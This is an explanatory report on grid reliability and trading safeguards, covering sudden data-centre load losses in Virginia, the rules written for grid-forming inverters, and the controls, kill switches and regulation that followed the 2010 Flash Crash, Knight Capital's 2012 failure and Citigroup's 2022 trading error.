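Customers can disturb a grid by disconnecting suddenly, just as generators can. On the evening of 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. The data centres switched to their own backup supplies, and about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared at once. Such a loss leaves a surplus of generation, which raises the frequency, and the voltage rises too because less power flows through the lines. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a big power station but not for the loss of this much demand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns planners to expect more such losses after ordinary faults.

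One reason the data centres disconnected together was a shared design habit that Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls "3 strikes you're out". The equipment counts disturbances and moves to backup power after the third. This makes sense for a single building with expensive computers. But the fault in Virginia was permanent, and each automatic attempt to restore a line with a permanent fault lowers the voltage again for everybody nearby, so many buildings can reach their third disturbance at much the same time. The owners had little reason to object because, as POWER Magazine points out, none of the trouble on the grid shows up as a problem in a data centre's own log.

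A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and NERC began asking whether it should regulate large customers. It found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers, and on 4 May 2026 it issued an alert at its most serious level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert contained seven "essential actions", but companies faced no penalty for ignoring them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

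Binding rules followed within months. In July, Texas's utility regulator approved ride-through requirements for data centres (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). That month FERC also directed NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include cryptocurrency mines (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

On 22 July 2026, within days of these decisions, roughly 3,000 MW of demand in northern Virginia moved to backup power after another fault on a 230-kilovolt line, Henry estimates in *Large Load Risk*. That is as much as continental Europe's whole reserve. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern US, brought its balance of supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, inside the 30 that NERC allows. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* calls it the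 largest event of its kind in PJM's area and quotes Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, who thought the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

NERC's draft standards passed their final ballot in October. They would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The 50 MW threshold may need watching, because sixty separate 49 MW sites would each fall below it but together equal the loss of July 2026. PRC-029-1 addresses the same problem among small power plants by counting together those that share a grid connection.

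## Requirements for grid-forming inverters

Ride-through rules keep inverters connected during a disturbance, but they rely on the grid still having a steady voltage for the inverters to return to. The spinning generators of large power stations have traditionally supplied that voltage. As those stations close, grid operators want some inverters to supply it instead. The operators therefore have to write requirements for controllers that manufacturers are still developing and whose software is a trade secret.

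### Grid-following inverters on weak grids

Most inverters are grid-following. They measure the voltage wave at their terminals, estimate its timing and feed in current in step with it. They control their current and rely on the grid to set the voltage.

On a weak grid, an inverter's own current substantially changes the voltage it measures. Engineers express a grid's strength as the short-circuit ratio, which is the power that a short circuit at the connection point would draw divided by the plant's rated power. A plant running at full current shifts the local voltage by about 5% at a ratio of 20 and about 50% at a ratio of 2. When the ratio is low, each correction the inverter makes disturbs its next measurement, and settings that were stable on a strong grid can produce growing swings.

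In a simulation reported in AEMO's *Voluntary Specification for Grid-forming Inverters* (2023), engineers made a test grid oscillate by retuning one grid-following inverter and lowering the short-circuit ratio from 2 to 1.1. When they added another grid-following inverter, it became unstable and tripped, as did a more modern type. Three models of grid-forming inverter each steadied the grid, and so did a synchronous condenser, a spinning generator without a turbine.

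An older guideline from VDE FNN, VDE's network forum, warns that operators of a large grid may not notice the problem for years. Grid-following inverters work as long as enough spinning generators run somewhere on the same grid. If a disturbance splits the grid, one part may have too few of these generators.

### Grid-forming inverters

A grid-forming inverter generates a voltage wave of its own and holds it nearly constant for the first moments after a disturbance. A reactance, the opposition that a coil presents to alternating current, lies between this internal voltage and the grid. NESO's *GBGF-I Phase Angle Jump Behaviour* (2026), a note by Britain's National Energy System Operator, gives the approximate power that flows between them:

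power = inverter voltage × grid voltage × sin(angle between the waves) / reactance

The plant delivers 0.58 of its rated power when both voltages are at their normal value of 1, the reactance is 0.3 and the plant's internal wave is 10 degrees ahead of the grid's. If a line trips and the grid's wave suddenly slips back by another 10 degrees, a change called a phase jump, the plant's output rises to 1.14 times its rated power. The extra power pulls the grid's wave forward again. The inverter doesn't have to detect the jump, because the power changes as soon as the angle does.

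A 30-degree jump in the grid's phase angle would require 2.1 times the inverter's rated power. According to AEMO's *Grid-forming Technology Access Standards* (2025), inverters can typically supply less than 1.5 times their rated current, because more would destroy their semiconductors. At that limit, a grid-forming inverter has to restrict its current and can no longer hold its voltage constant.

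### Inertia

Spinning generators also slow down changes in frequency, because their rotors release energy as they lose speed. When a power station fails, the initial rate at which the frequency falls is

rate of change = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply the system's full rated power. If a 150 GW system at 50 Hz loses 3 GW, its frequency falls by 0.1 Hz per second with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, and by 0.5 Hz per second with a constant of 1 second. If the reserve did not respond, the frequency would reach 49 Hz, where European grids start cutting off customers, after ten seconds in the first case and two in the second.

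A grid-forming inverter can add power as the grid's frequency falls. The grid's voltage wave drops behind the inverter's internal wave, and the growing angle between them makes more power flow. Software determines how quickly the internal wave then slows to match. A grid-following inverter can also add power, but only after it has measured the change in frequency.

To provide inertia, a grid-forming inverter needs a source of energy, usually a battery, and enough spare capacity to deliver that energy. In AEMO's 2023 example, a battery provided its full inertia of about 2,000 megawatt-seconds only while it was discharging at less than a fifth of its rated power. Above that, its contribution shrank as its output approached the limit. A single inertia constant, which works well for a spinning generator, therefore describes a battery poorly.

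### Defining the device from outside

The final version of NESO's *GC0137* (2021), the proposal to add grid-forming inverters to Britain's Grid Code, covers any design that behaves like a voltage source behind a reactance. The simplest rule would have prescribed an algorithm that simulates a spinning generator. Britain started close to that, and *GC0137* records that the capability was formerly called "Virtual Synchronous Machine". In 2024 the regulator also approved removing a restriction on virtual impedance, which means imitating part of the reactance in software.

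The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) decided against putting grid-forming plants under its rules for spinning generators. Inverters supply much less current during a fault than spinning generators do, and AEMO feared that manufacturers would have to copy the limitations of those machines. It proposed to define a grid-forming plant by how it behaves at its grid connection. Under this proposal, the plant must oppose fast changes in voltage, frequency and phase within 20 milliseconds, unless it has reached its current limit or run out of energy.

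AEMO's 2023 simulations of a 20-degree phase jump showed that response speed alone does not identify a grid-forming inverter. A modern grid-following inverter responded almost as fast as the grid-forming ones, but its response soon faded. AEMO therefore also expects a grid-forming inverter to keep running after the last spinning generator disconnects.

A definition can also be too demanding. Some operators associate grid-forming plants with black start, the ability to restart a dead grid. *Testing the Performance of Grid-Forming Resources*, by the energy engineers' association ESIG, points out that some conventional power stations form the grid but cannot do this. ESIG recommends a small set of core functions and treats the rest as options that an operator can buy.

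### What the specifications require

Britain's requirements are the most detailed on faults. According to NESO's *Grid Forming Guidance Note*, a plant has to meet these conditions:

- **Phase jump:** It responds in proportion up to a limit, for which NESO recommends 5 degrees, and stays connected through a jump of at least 60 degrees.
- **Frequency ramp:** It stays connected while the frequency changes by up to 2 Hz per second, measured over half a second. Other power plants only have to withstand 1 Hz per second.
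- **Fault:** It starts to inject current within 5 milliseconds. If the voltage drops to zero, the current must reach at least the plant's declared peak rating.

The code fixes the kind of response but leaves much of its size to the owner, who declares the peak rating and the amount of inertia. To compare inertia between designs, NESO rearranges the frequency formula to calculate an equivalent inertia constant. For example, a 100-megavolt-ampere battery that adds 20 MW when the frequency falls by 1 Hz per second has a constant of 20 × 50 / (2 × 100), or 5 seconds. The code also requires controls that adjust power in response to outside signals to have a bandwidth below 5 Hz, to avoid resonance with the grid.

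Australia's 2023 specification is voluntary and mostly qualitative. A plant should respond to phase jumps almost instantaneously and must be able to provide inertia, but the specification sets no amount. When a plant reaches its limit on current, its behaviour must be smooth and stable. AEMO added numbers in a companion document on testing, *Voluntary Specification for Grid-forming Inverters* (2024), but based most of them on engineering judgement. AEMO's later proposals would require plants to withstand phase jumps of 40 to 60 degrees, but leave open how much current a plant should supply during unbalanced faults and how far its active power may fall.

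Germany's guideline, VDE FNN's *Technical requirements for grid-forming capabilities including provision of inertia* (2026), sets the conditions for selling inertia to the grid operators. Manufacturers have to measure how a unit responds to phase steps, to prescribed curves of rising and falling frequency, and to faults that push it to its current limit. They must also show that it can run in an artificial island grid without help. The requirements take up about 23 pages and the procedures for verifying them about 100.

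In the US, the UNIFI Consortium, led by a national laboratory, a university and an industry research institute, publishes specifications that any manufacturer's product should be able to meet. The latest edition, *UNIFI Specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2026), sets requirements for both the power system and the individual inverter. In *Universal Input-Output Model of GFM Functions and Data-Driven Verification Methods*, Gross, Ramasubramanian and Paz say the consortium aims to make inverters work together without manufacturers or grid operators revealing proprietary information. Individual grid operators set the numerical limits.

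The European Union is still revising its connection code. IEA PVPS's *Provision of frequency related services from PV systems* (2024) notes that the 2023 draft would require synthetic inertia from inverter-based plants above a certain size. ENTSO-E's *Grid forming capability of power park modules* (2024) proposes accompanying tests, including phase steps, frequency ramps combined with phase steps, faults and the loss of the last spinning generator. National operators would choose many of the values.

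Gupta, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Compliance Assessment of Grid-Forming Devices*, compare the phase-jump requirements of six organisations.

| Organisation | Required response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| NESO (Britain) | Power that opposes the jump, with no fixed size | Under 5 ms |
| Fingrid (Finland) | Power that opposes the jump | Starts within a few ms, complete within 10 ms |
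| AEMO (Australia) | At least 0.2 of rated power per 10 degrees | 15 ms |
| MISO (central US) | At least 0.2 of rated power per 10 degrees | 15 ms |
| ERCOT (Texas) | At least 0.2 of rated power per 10 degrees | 16.7 ms |
| ENTSO-E (Europe) | 50–70% of a current calculated from the plant's reactance | 10 ms |

*ERCOT also requires that the plant's power not fall below its earlier level for 50 ms after the jump.*

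The three operators that require 0.2 use the same test, with a short-circuit ratio of 3 and the plant at half power. By the power formula, a plant with a reactance of 0.3 would add about 0.25, so it would pass narrowly. On a weaker grid, the same plant would add less. ENTSO-E avoids this dependence on the test grid by calculating the expected current from the plant's own reactance.

### Proving compliance without seeing the code

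Operators cannot change the frequency of a national grid to see how a battery reacts, so they rely heavily on simulations. The manufacturers' models hide the inverter's program, as at West Murray, but engineers can still test the models with an impedance scan. They add a small voltage ripple at one frequency, record the resulting current, and divide the voltage by the current. Repeating this across many frequencies shows where the inverter would damp oscillations and where it might amplify them. The scan is valid only for small disturbances, so it gives little information about a fault, which pushes the inverter to its current limit and into a different control mode.

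AEMO's 2024 framework consists of seven simulation tests. In one setup, a spinning generator, a load, the plant and a half-size copy of the plant share a single connection. The generator then disconnects, and the two plants have to carry the load between them. This checks whether plants of the same design work together, much like the first group of tests that the IETF sets for new congestion control algorithms, but it cannot reveal a clash between two manufacturers' designs. Stabilising nearby grid-following inverters is one of the main reasons for wanting grid-forming plants, but AEMO does not test for it directly because those inverters fail in too many different ways for one test to be reliable. AEMO assumes that a plant that passes all seven tests can stabilise them.

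All seven tests rely on the model matching the equipment on site, but there is disagreement about how to ensure that it does. In Britain, the owner must validate the model against measurements before the plant gets permission to operate. These measurements may come from a factory test or a comparable site. If later monitoring shows a mismatch, the owner has at most 54 days to supply a corrected model. If the owner misses the deadline, NESO may restrict the plant.

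Germany relies on accredited certifiers, and VDE wants the European code to allow the same. In its July 2026 comments on the EU draft, *Komitologieverfahren zur Novellierung des EU-Netzkodex mit Netzanschlussbestimmungen für Stromerzeuger* (2026), VDE objects that the wording would not let a country require accredited bodies to check the main grid-forming settings once a plant is running. VDE's members include both manufacturers and grid operators, so support for independent checks is not limited to one group.

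Even an accurate model may pass or fail depending on the meter. Suppose an inverter responds fully and instantly to a phase jump. A meter that averages power over one 20-millisecond cycle shows the power climbing steadily and reaching 90% only after 18 milliseconds, which would break a 15-millisecond limit. Gupta and colleagues found that the length of this averaging window changed both the apparent size and the apparent speed of a response. They propose setting limits on the response at each frequency, as in an impedance scan, which makes the result largely independent of the meter and the test grid. So far they have demonstrated the method only on generic models.

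AEMO has also studied manufacturers' models of the grid-forming batteries that an Australian government agency funded. Several missed the existing standard, which expected a plant's reactive current to rise within 40 milliseconds of a fault, because their current began to rise quickly but then climbed slowly. In some simulations, the support faded during a long fault to below its pre-fault level. In others, the inverter switched to current limiting at a bad moment and lost synchronism with the grid.

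Some of the shortfalls came from standards written for grid-following inverters, and Australia has since relaxed a few of these standards. But AEMO also observed that developers increasingly cite the peculiarities of grid-forming technology to negotiate weaker standards. A plant could run as grid-forming in normal conditions and revert to grid-following during a disturbance, choosing whichever tests were easier. AEMO wants to classify plants as grid-forming only if they stay grid-forming in both conditions.

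### Interactions between compliant inverters

Grid-forming inverters can have trouble on strong grids, whereas grid-following inverters have most trouble on weak ones. On a strong grid, only a small reactance separates a grid-forming inverter from the next voltage source, so a small change in angle causes a large change in power.

Grid-forming inverters usually share load through droop, which means that each lowers its frequency slightly as its output rises. Gupta and colleagues give equations for this common design. They imply a damping factor, which measures how quickly swings die out, of

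damping = ½ × √(reactance / (droop × smoothing time))

Here the smoothing time is how long the inverter averages its own power measurement. The example below describes an inverter that smooths over 0.05 seconds and lowers its frequency by 2% at full output on a 50 Hz grid (a droop of 6.28 radians per second).

| Reactance to the next voltage source | Next source is a large, steady grid | Next source is an identical inverter |
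|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

*Damping factors. At 0.7 the inverter overshoots by about 5% after a disturbance, and at 0.24 by about 45%.*

The identical inverter reduces damping because both inverters correct the same angle at once, which doubles the combined gain, as with the pumps on the shared tank. All four cases satisfy the British code, which allows any damping factor between 0.2 and 5. The calculation leaves out the faster voltage controls and the current limits, so real inverters may do better or worse. The calculation agrees with AEMO's warning that more inertia can increase swings on strong grids, since a longer smoothing time gives this design more inertia and less damping.

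NESO requires each plant not to interfere with other users' equipment, and AEMO proposes that no plant may worsen oscillations. Both goals are right, but a manufacturer cannot test against neighbours whose designs are secret or don't exist yet. The grid operator is better placed to run these tests because it can combine the confidential models, as AEMO did for the solar farms in West Murray.

Field evidence on grid-forming interactions is still thin. VDE FNN's older guideline mentions reports from small networks where the frequency became more "unsettled" after a new power plant started, though it doesn't identify the plants as grid-forming. AEMO's 2025 paper notes abnormal behaviour in grid-forming inverters that AEMO had not seen in grid-following inverters or conventional generators. AEMO still has to investigate, among other questions, how several grid-forming plants should coordinate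 on a weak grid and whether they could disturb each other on a strong one. IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, calls its case study results promising and asks for more demonstration projects.

### Voluntary rules and markets in 2026

Few countries require every new inverter to be grid-forming, partly because of cost. Holding back capacity for a disturbance reduces an inverter's revenue, whereas staying connected during one usually costs nothing once the settings are right.

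Ofgem's *Grid Code modification GC0137 Authority Decision* approved Britain's grid-forming specification as a non-mandatory minimum, and NESO buys the capability through market arrangements. An expert group is revising the definitions and the fault-current rules, so parts of the current guidance are interim. Ireland's February 2026 strategy also begins with voluntary provisions, according to EirGrid's *Grid Forming Requirements for HVDC*.

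Germany combines the two approaches. VDE FNN's *Requirements for system stability* describes an inertia market due to start at the beginning of 2026 and new connection rules that will include grid-forming requirements. In a June talk, Malekian (2026) expected the minimum requirements to arrive around 2030. Until then, the network operators' own equipment and the market have to cover the need.

The European code is late. Alberto Cerretti of the standards body CENELEC complained that Italy's plans still relied on the December 2023 draft, leaving manufacturers unsure what to build, according to minutes of the Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee. The draft that VDE received in June 2026 made no substantive changes to the grid-forming article in the December 2023 draft. Meanwhile, IEEE and the International Electrotechnical Commission have produced the first draft parts of a joint standard,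 which draw on the American, Australian and German documents, according to a report for Australia's science agency CSIRO.

Australia has also delayed its final proposal for a binding rule by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to AEMO's *Grid forming technology access standards technical requirements review*. Network companies need an answer sooner. Transgrid, which runs the high-voltage network in New South Wales, has proposed replacing two of five planned synchronous condensers with 900 MW of grid-forming batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid-forming BESS not yet confirmed for minimum system strength in Australia* reports that this depends on proof that batteries can provide the minimum level of system strength, and that AEMO has launched a trial of the current they supply during faults.

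## Order controls, kill switches and testing for trading algorithms

When a program sells heavily on an exchange, the price falls, and other firms' programs detect the lower price within milliseconds and send orders in response. On 6 May 2010, programs from many firms in US markets reinforced one another in this way, although none of them had broken down. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one US firm's program cost the firm more than $460 million.

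### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, takes this account from a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

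The buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold few contracts at a time. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, the combined holdings of these and similar short-term traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the fund company wanted to sell. The programs soon began selling contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the joint report's figures for the worst period, about 15 seconds long, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

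Because the fund company's program tied its sales to 9% of trading volume, those 27,000 contracts allowed it to sell about 2,400 more over the next minute, worth some $130 million, although the high-frequency traders had absorbed only 200. The formula treated high volume as a sign that the market could take more, but much of the volume came from traders reselling what they had just bought.

By 2:45:28 buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and were almost back to their earlier level by 3:08, even though the fund company's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause covered only the E-mini, and over 20,000 trades in more than 300 individual shares and funds went through at prices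 at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The data firm Nanex argues that the fund company's program never sent orders designed to trade immediately, so it would have waited for buyers rather than chasing the price down. The finance researchers Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were designed to trade immediately. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that day without meaning to trade. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

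Kirilenko and colleagues compared high-frequency traders' buying and selling with price changes second by second, and found the same relationship during the 2010 Flash Crash as on the three days before it. This is probably their most important finding for regulators, because a test under ordinary conditions would have shown the same behaviour and given no warning.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

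Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to small omissions over nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function in SMARS called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares already traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was full.
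2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the servers but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require anybody to check the work, and nobody did.

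When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. The counter no longer worked there, so the server kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled. From 212 small customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

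Knight had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw positions building up in an account meant for unmatched trades. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the bug while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well.

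### Which controls would have stopped it

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. The EU's rules for trading firms, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, list the standard controls. Knight's published figures make it possible to estimate what each would have done.

| Control | What it blocks | Likely effect at Knight |
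|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders too far from a reference price | None in most stocks, since the price moved by more than 10% in only 37 of 154 |
| Maximum order value and maximum order volume | Single orders that are unusually large | None, since the average trade was about 100 shares |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | Depends on whether the limit applies to each stock or to the whole firm |
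| Repeated-execution throttle | Any further run of a strategy after a set number | Stops each order after about 14 seconds, if the limit is 100 trades per customer order |
| Capital or position limit | Orders that would take the total beyond a set amount | Stops the router after about one second, if the limit is the account's $2 million |

*Times assume that trades and positions grew at a steady rate for 45 minutes.*

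Price collars and order-size limits protect against errors such as a trader typing too many zeros. Knight's orders were individually normal. Knight had a collar that blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best price when the customer's order arrived, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, as these were. A collar that keeps updating its reference price would have been even weaker, because it follows the price that the faulty program is moving.

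Knight made almost 1,500 trades per second overall, which might not have stood out at a firm of its size, but about ten per second in each affected stock. A message limit would therefore have had to apply to each stock separately. The throttle is a better fit, because RTS 6 requires it to disable a trading system after a preset number of repetitions until a designated person switches the system on again. A throttle set at 100 trades per customer order would have let through about half a percent of the trades that took place.

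The account where the positions piled up already had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The SEC also points to a simpler check, comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. This would have caught the fault as soon as the first customer's order was filled.

### Kill switches

Delay is expensive even with a kill switch. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute before its orders stopped. RTS 6 requires every firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says in a published answer that a firm should be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision.

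Cancelling open orders would not have prevented Knight's losses, because they came from trades already made and orders not yet sent. A useful kill switch also has to stop new orders. RTS 6 covers this separately by requiring firms to plan how to shut down an algorithm or a whole trading system. Even a complete kill switch leaves the firm with the positions it has built up, which someone then has to sell.

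Shutting down can also hurt the market. If a firm that supplies a large share of the buy orders withdraws them all at once, prices can fall sharply, much as a grid's frequency falls when many inverters disconnect together. RTS 6 therefore requires that a firm be able to shut down its systems without creating disorderly trading, and ESMA suggests gradual procedures alongside a single-button kill switch. Stopping quickly can conflict with stopping in an orderly way, so a firm has to decide in advance which algorithms it can safely stop immediately.

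### The SEC's market access rule

Knight was already breaking a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires a broker that sends orders to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

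The rule is performance-based and sets no numbers. This makes sense for an industry in which one firm trades for pension funds and another trades a thousand times a second, but much depends on how honestly and imaginatively each firm reviews itself. Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight met the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting mistake that nobody noticed.

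Knight Capital had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in use after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million the following Monday. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether other systems could also send bad orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant, whom it could not dismiss without the SEC staff's consent, and carry out the consultant's recommendations. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the loss was surely the stronger warning to other brokers.

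### RTS 6: testing and yearly self-assessment

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading apply to any trading where a computer determines an individual feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing. A program that only chooses the exchange is not covered, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). Knight's router would probably have been covered, because it also decided how to split the orders.

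RTS 6 is much more detailed than the American rule, though it too leaves the size of most limits to the firm. Before deploying an algorithm or substantially changing it, a firm must test it outside the live market and get approval from a person chosen by senior management. The firm must also limit how many instruments a new algorithm can trade, how large its positions can be and how many exchanges it can use. Once the algorithm is running, the trader and an independent risk team must both monitor it, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. A broker that lets clients send orders directly to an exchange must put those orders through its own controls, and only the broker may change the settings.

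The regulation requires several sorts of test:

- A conformance test checks that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems and reads its data correctly. This is mostly a check against a format standard.
- Behavioural tests must show that the algorithm does not act in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works when markets are under stress.
- A yearly stress test runs the firm's systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

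The behavioural tests come closest to covering the danger seen in 2010, but a firm cannot test against its competitors' secret algorithms. It can replay old market data, which does not react to the new algorithm's orders, or simulate other traders, which requires guessing what they would do. The stress test mainly shows whether the computers can keep up, and doubling the recent peak may be too little. According to the futures industry association FIA, E-mini volume during the worst half-hour in 2010 was ten times its average, although a six-month peak is higher than an average.

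Each year the firm must also assess its algorithms and controls in a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. It must fix any faults it finds. This is more demanding than the review Knight carried out, but it is still a self-assessment. For an accident like Knight's, the routine rules on system changes are more useful. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review every material change to the live system beforehand, and requires records of who made and approved it. The SEC thought that a written procedure for double-checking the new code could have prevented the accident.

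### Citigroup in May 2022

Citigroup had many controls of this kind and still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader in its London office meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but entered a figure in the wrong field and created a $444 billion basket. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm to sell in portions over the rest of the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The main Stockholm share index fell by about 8% at one point.

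Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in 2024. They found that a pop-up on the trader's screen had listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible, and that the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and its staff were slow to escalate alerts from its monitoring.

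The algorithm worked as designed. Splitting a large order into small portions is a sensible way to limit its effect on prices, but each portion can then pass checks on single orders. Citigroup and Knight both needed a limit on the total that nobody at a trading desk could override alone. RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

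### ESMA's briefing of February 2026

In a joint exercise in 2022, European supervisors found that firms' pre-trade control practices differed widely and were not always robust. On 26 February 2026 ESMA (2026) published a supervisory briefing to make national regulators' expectations more alike. The briefing is not binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

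The briefing separates mandatory hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, from strongly recommended soft blocks, which only warn the trader. This distinction mattered at Citigroup. Traders, risk managers, compliance staff and engineers should set the limits together, justify them with data and record how often each control triggers. Those records could be valuable because a limit that never triggers may be far too loose, and traders learn to click through one that triggers all day.

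ESMA also says that a firm using somebody else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. The firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. An order can count as algorithmic trading even if a person approves it before it goes out. The firm must retest an algorithm after any change that might alter its behaviour or risk.

RTS 6 does not mention AI, so the briefing adds guidance for firms that use it. They should cover AI's effect on trading decisions in their yearly self-assessment, their compliance staff should understand in general terms how the systems work, and the algorithms should be explainable. CMS doubts that many AI tools are explainable. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat trading as a high-risk use, a classification that would bring much stricter duties, but ESMA points out that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

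Position limits and throttles arguably suit learned controllers better than explanations, since they work whether or not anybody understands why the program sent an order. Some proposals for AI agents borrow the kill switch for the same reason. An explanation of one firm's model would also be little help in predicting what happens when several firms have trained similar models on the same price data and all of the models sell.

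### Regulation AT and the source code dispute

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for futures trading, called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The proposal would have required trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades and the exchanges each to run pre-trade controls. Many firms trading with their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time and follow standards for developing, testing and monitoring their algorithms.

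Most of the opposition was about source code. Firms would have had to keep it in a repository and hand it over to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a government agency might leak it or lose it to hackers. Supporters argued that regulators could hardly investigate an algorithm's behaviour without seeing how it worked. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that required the commissioners to approve each request and limited registration to firms with high trading volumes, but the objections continued.

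The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020. It rejected the source code provision and the new registration duty, and said it no longer favoured such prescriptive rules. In December 2020 it adopted three short principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls. It must also promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption, its causes and the remedy.

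The principles are easier to keep up to date, and every order has to pass through an exchange, so no firm can avoid the controls by staying unregistered. But the CFTC dropped the testing rules along with access to source code, although the arguments against access did not apply to testing. Access to code would probably have helped less than either side assumed. Knight's engineers had all their own code and still could not find the fault in 45 minutes, and the eighth server was running a different program from the one they thought they had installed.

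### Trading halts

Trading firms cannot test for an event like that of May 2010, but an exchange can respond to one because it sees every order sent to it and can stop trading when their combined effect is dangerous. In the EU this falls under RTS 7, the companion standard for trading venues. The FCA's edition of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to have arrangements for managing volatility, their own pre-trade controls, their members' kill switches and suspending a member's access. A draft successor, RTS 7a, would explicitly require every venue to have circuit breakers, such as trading halts or price collars, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

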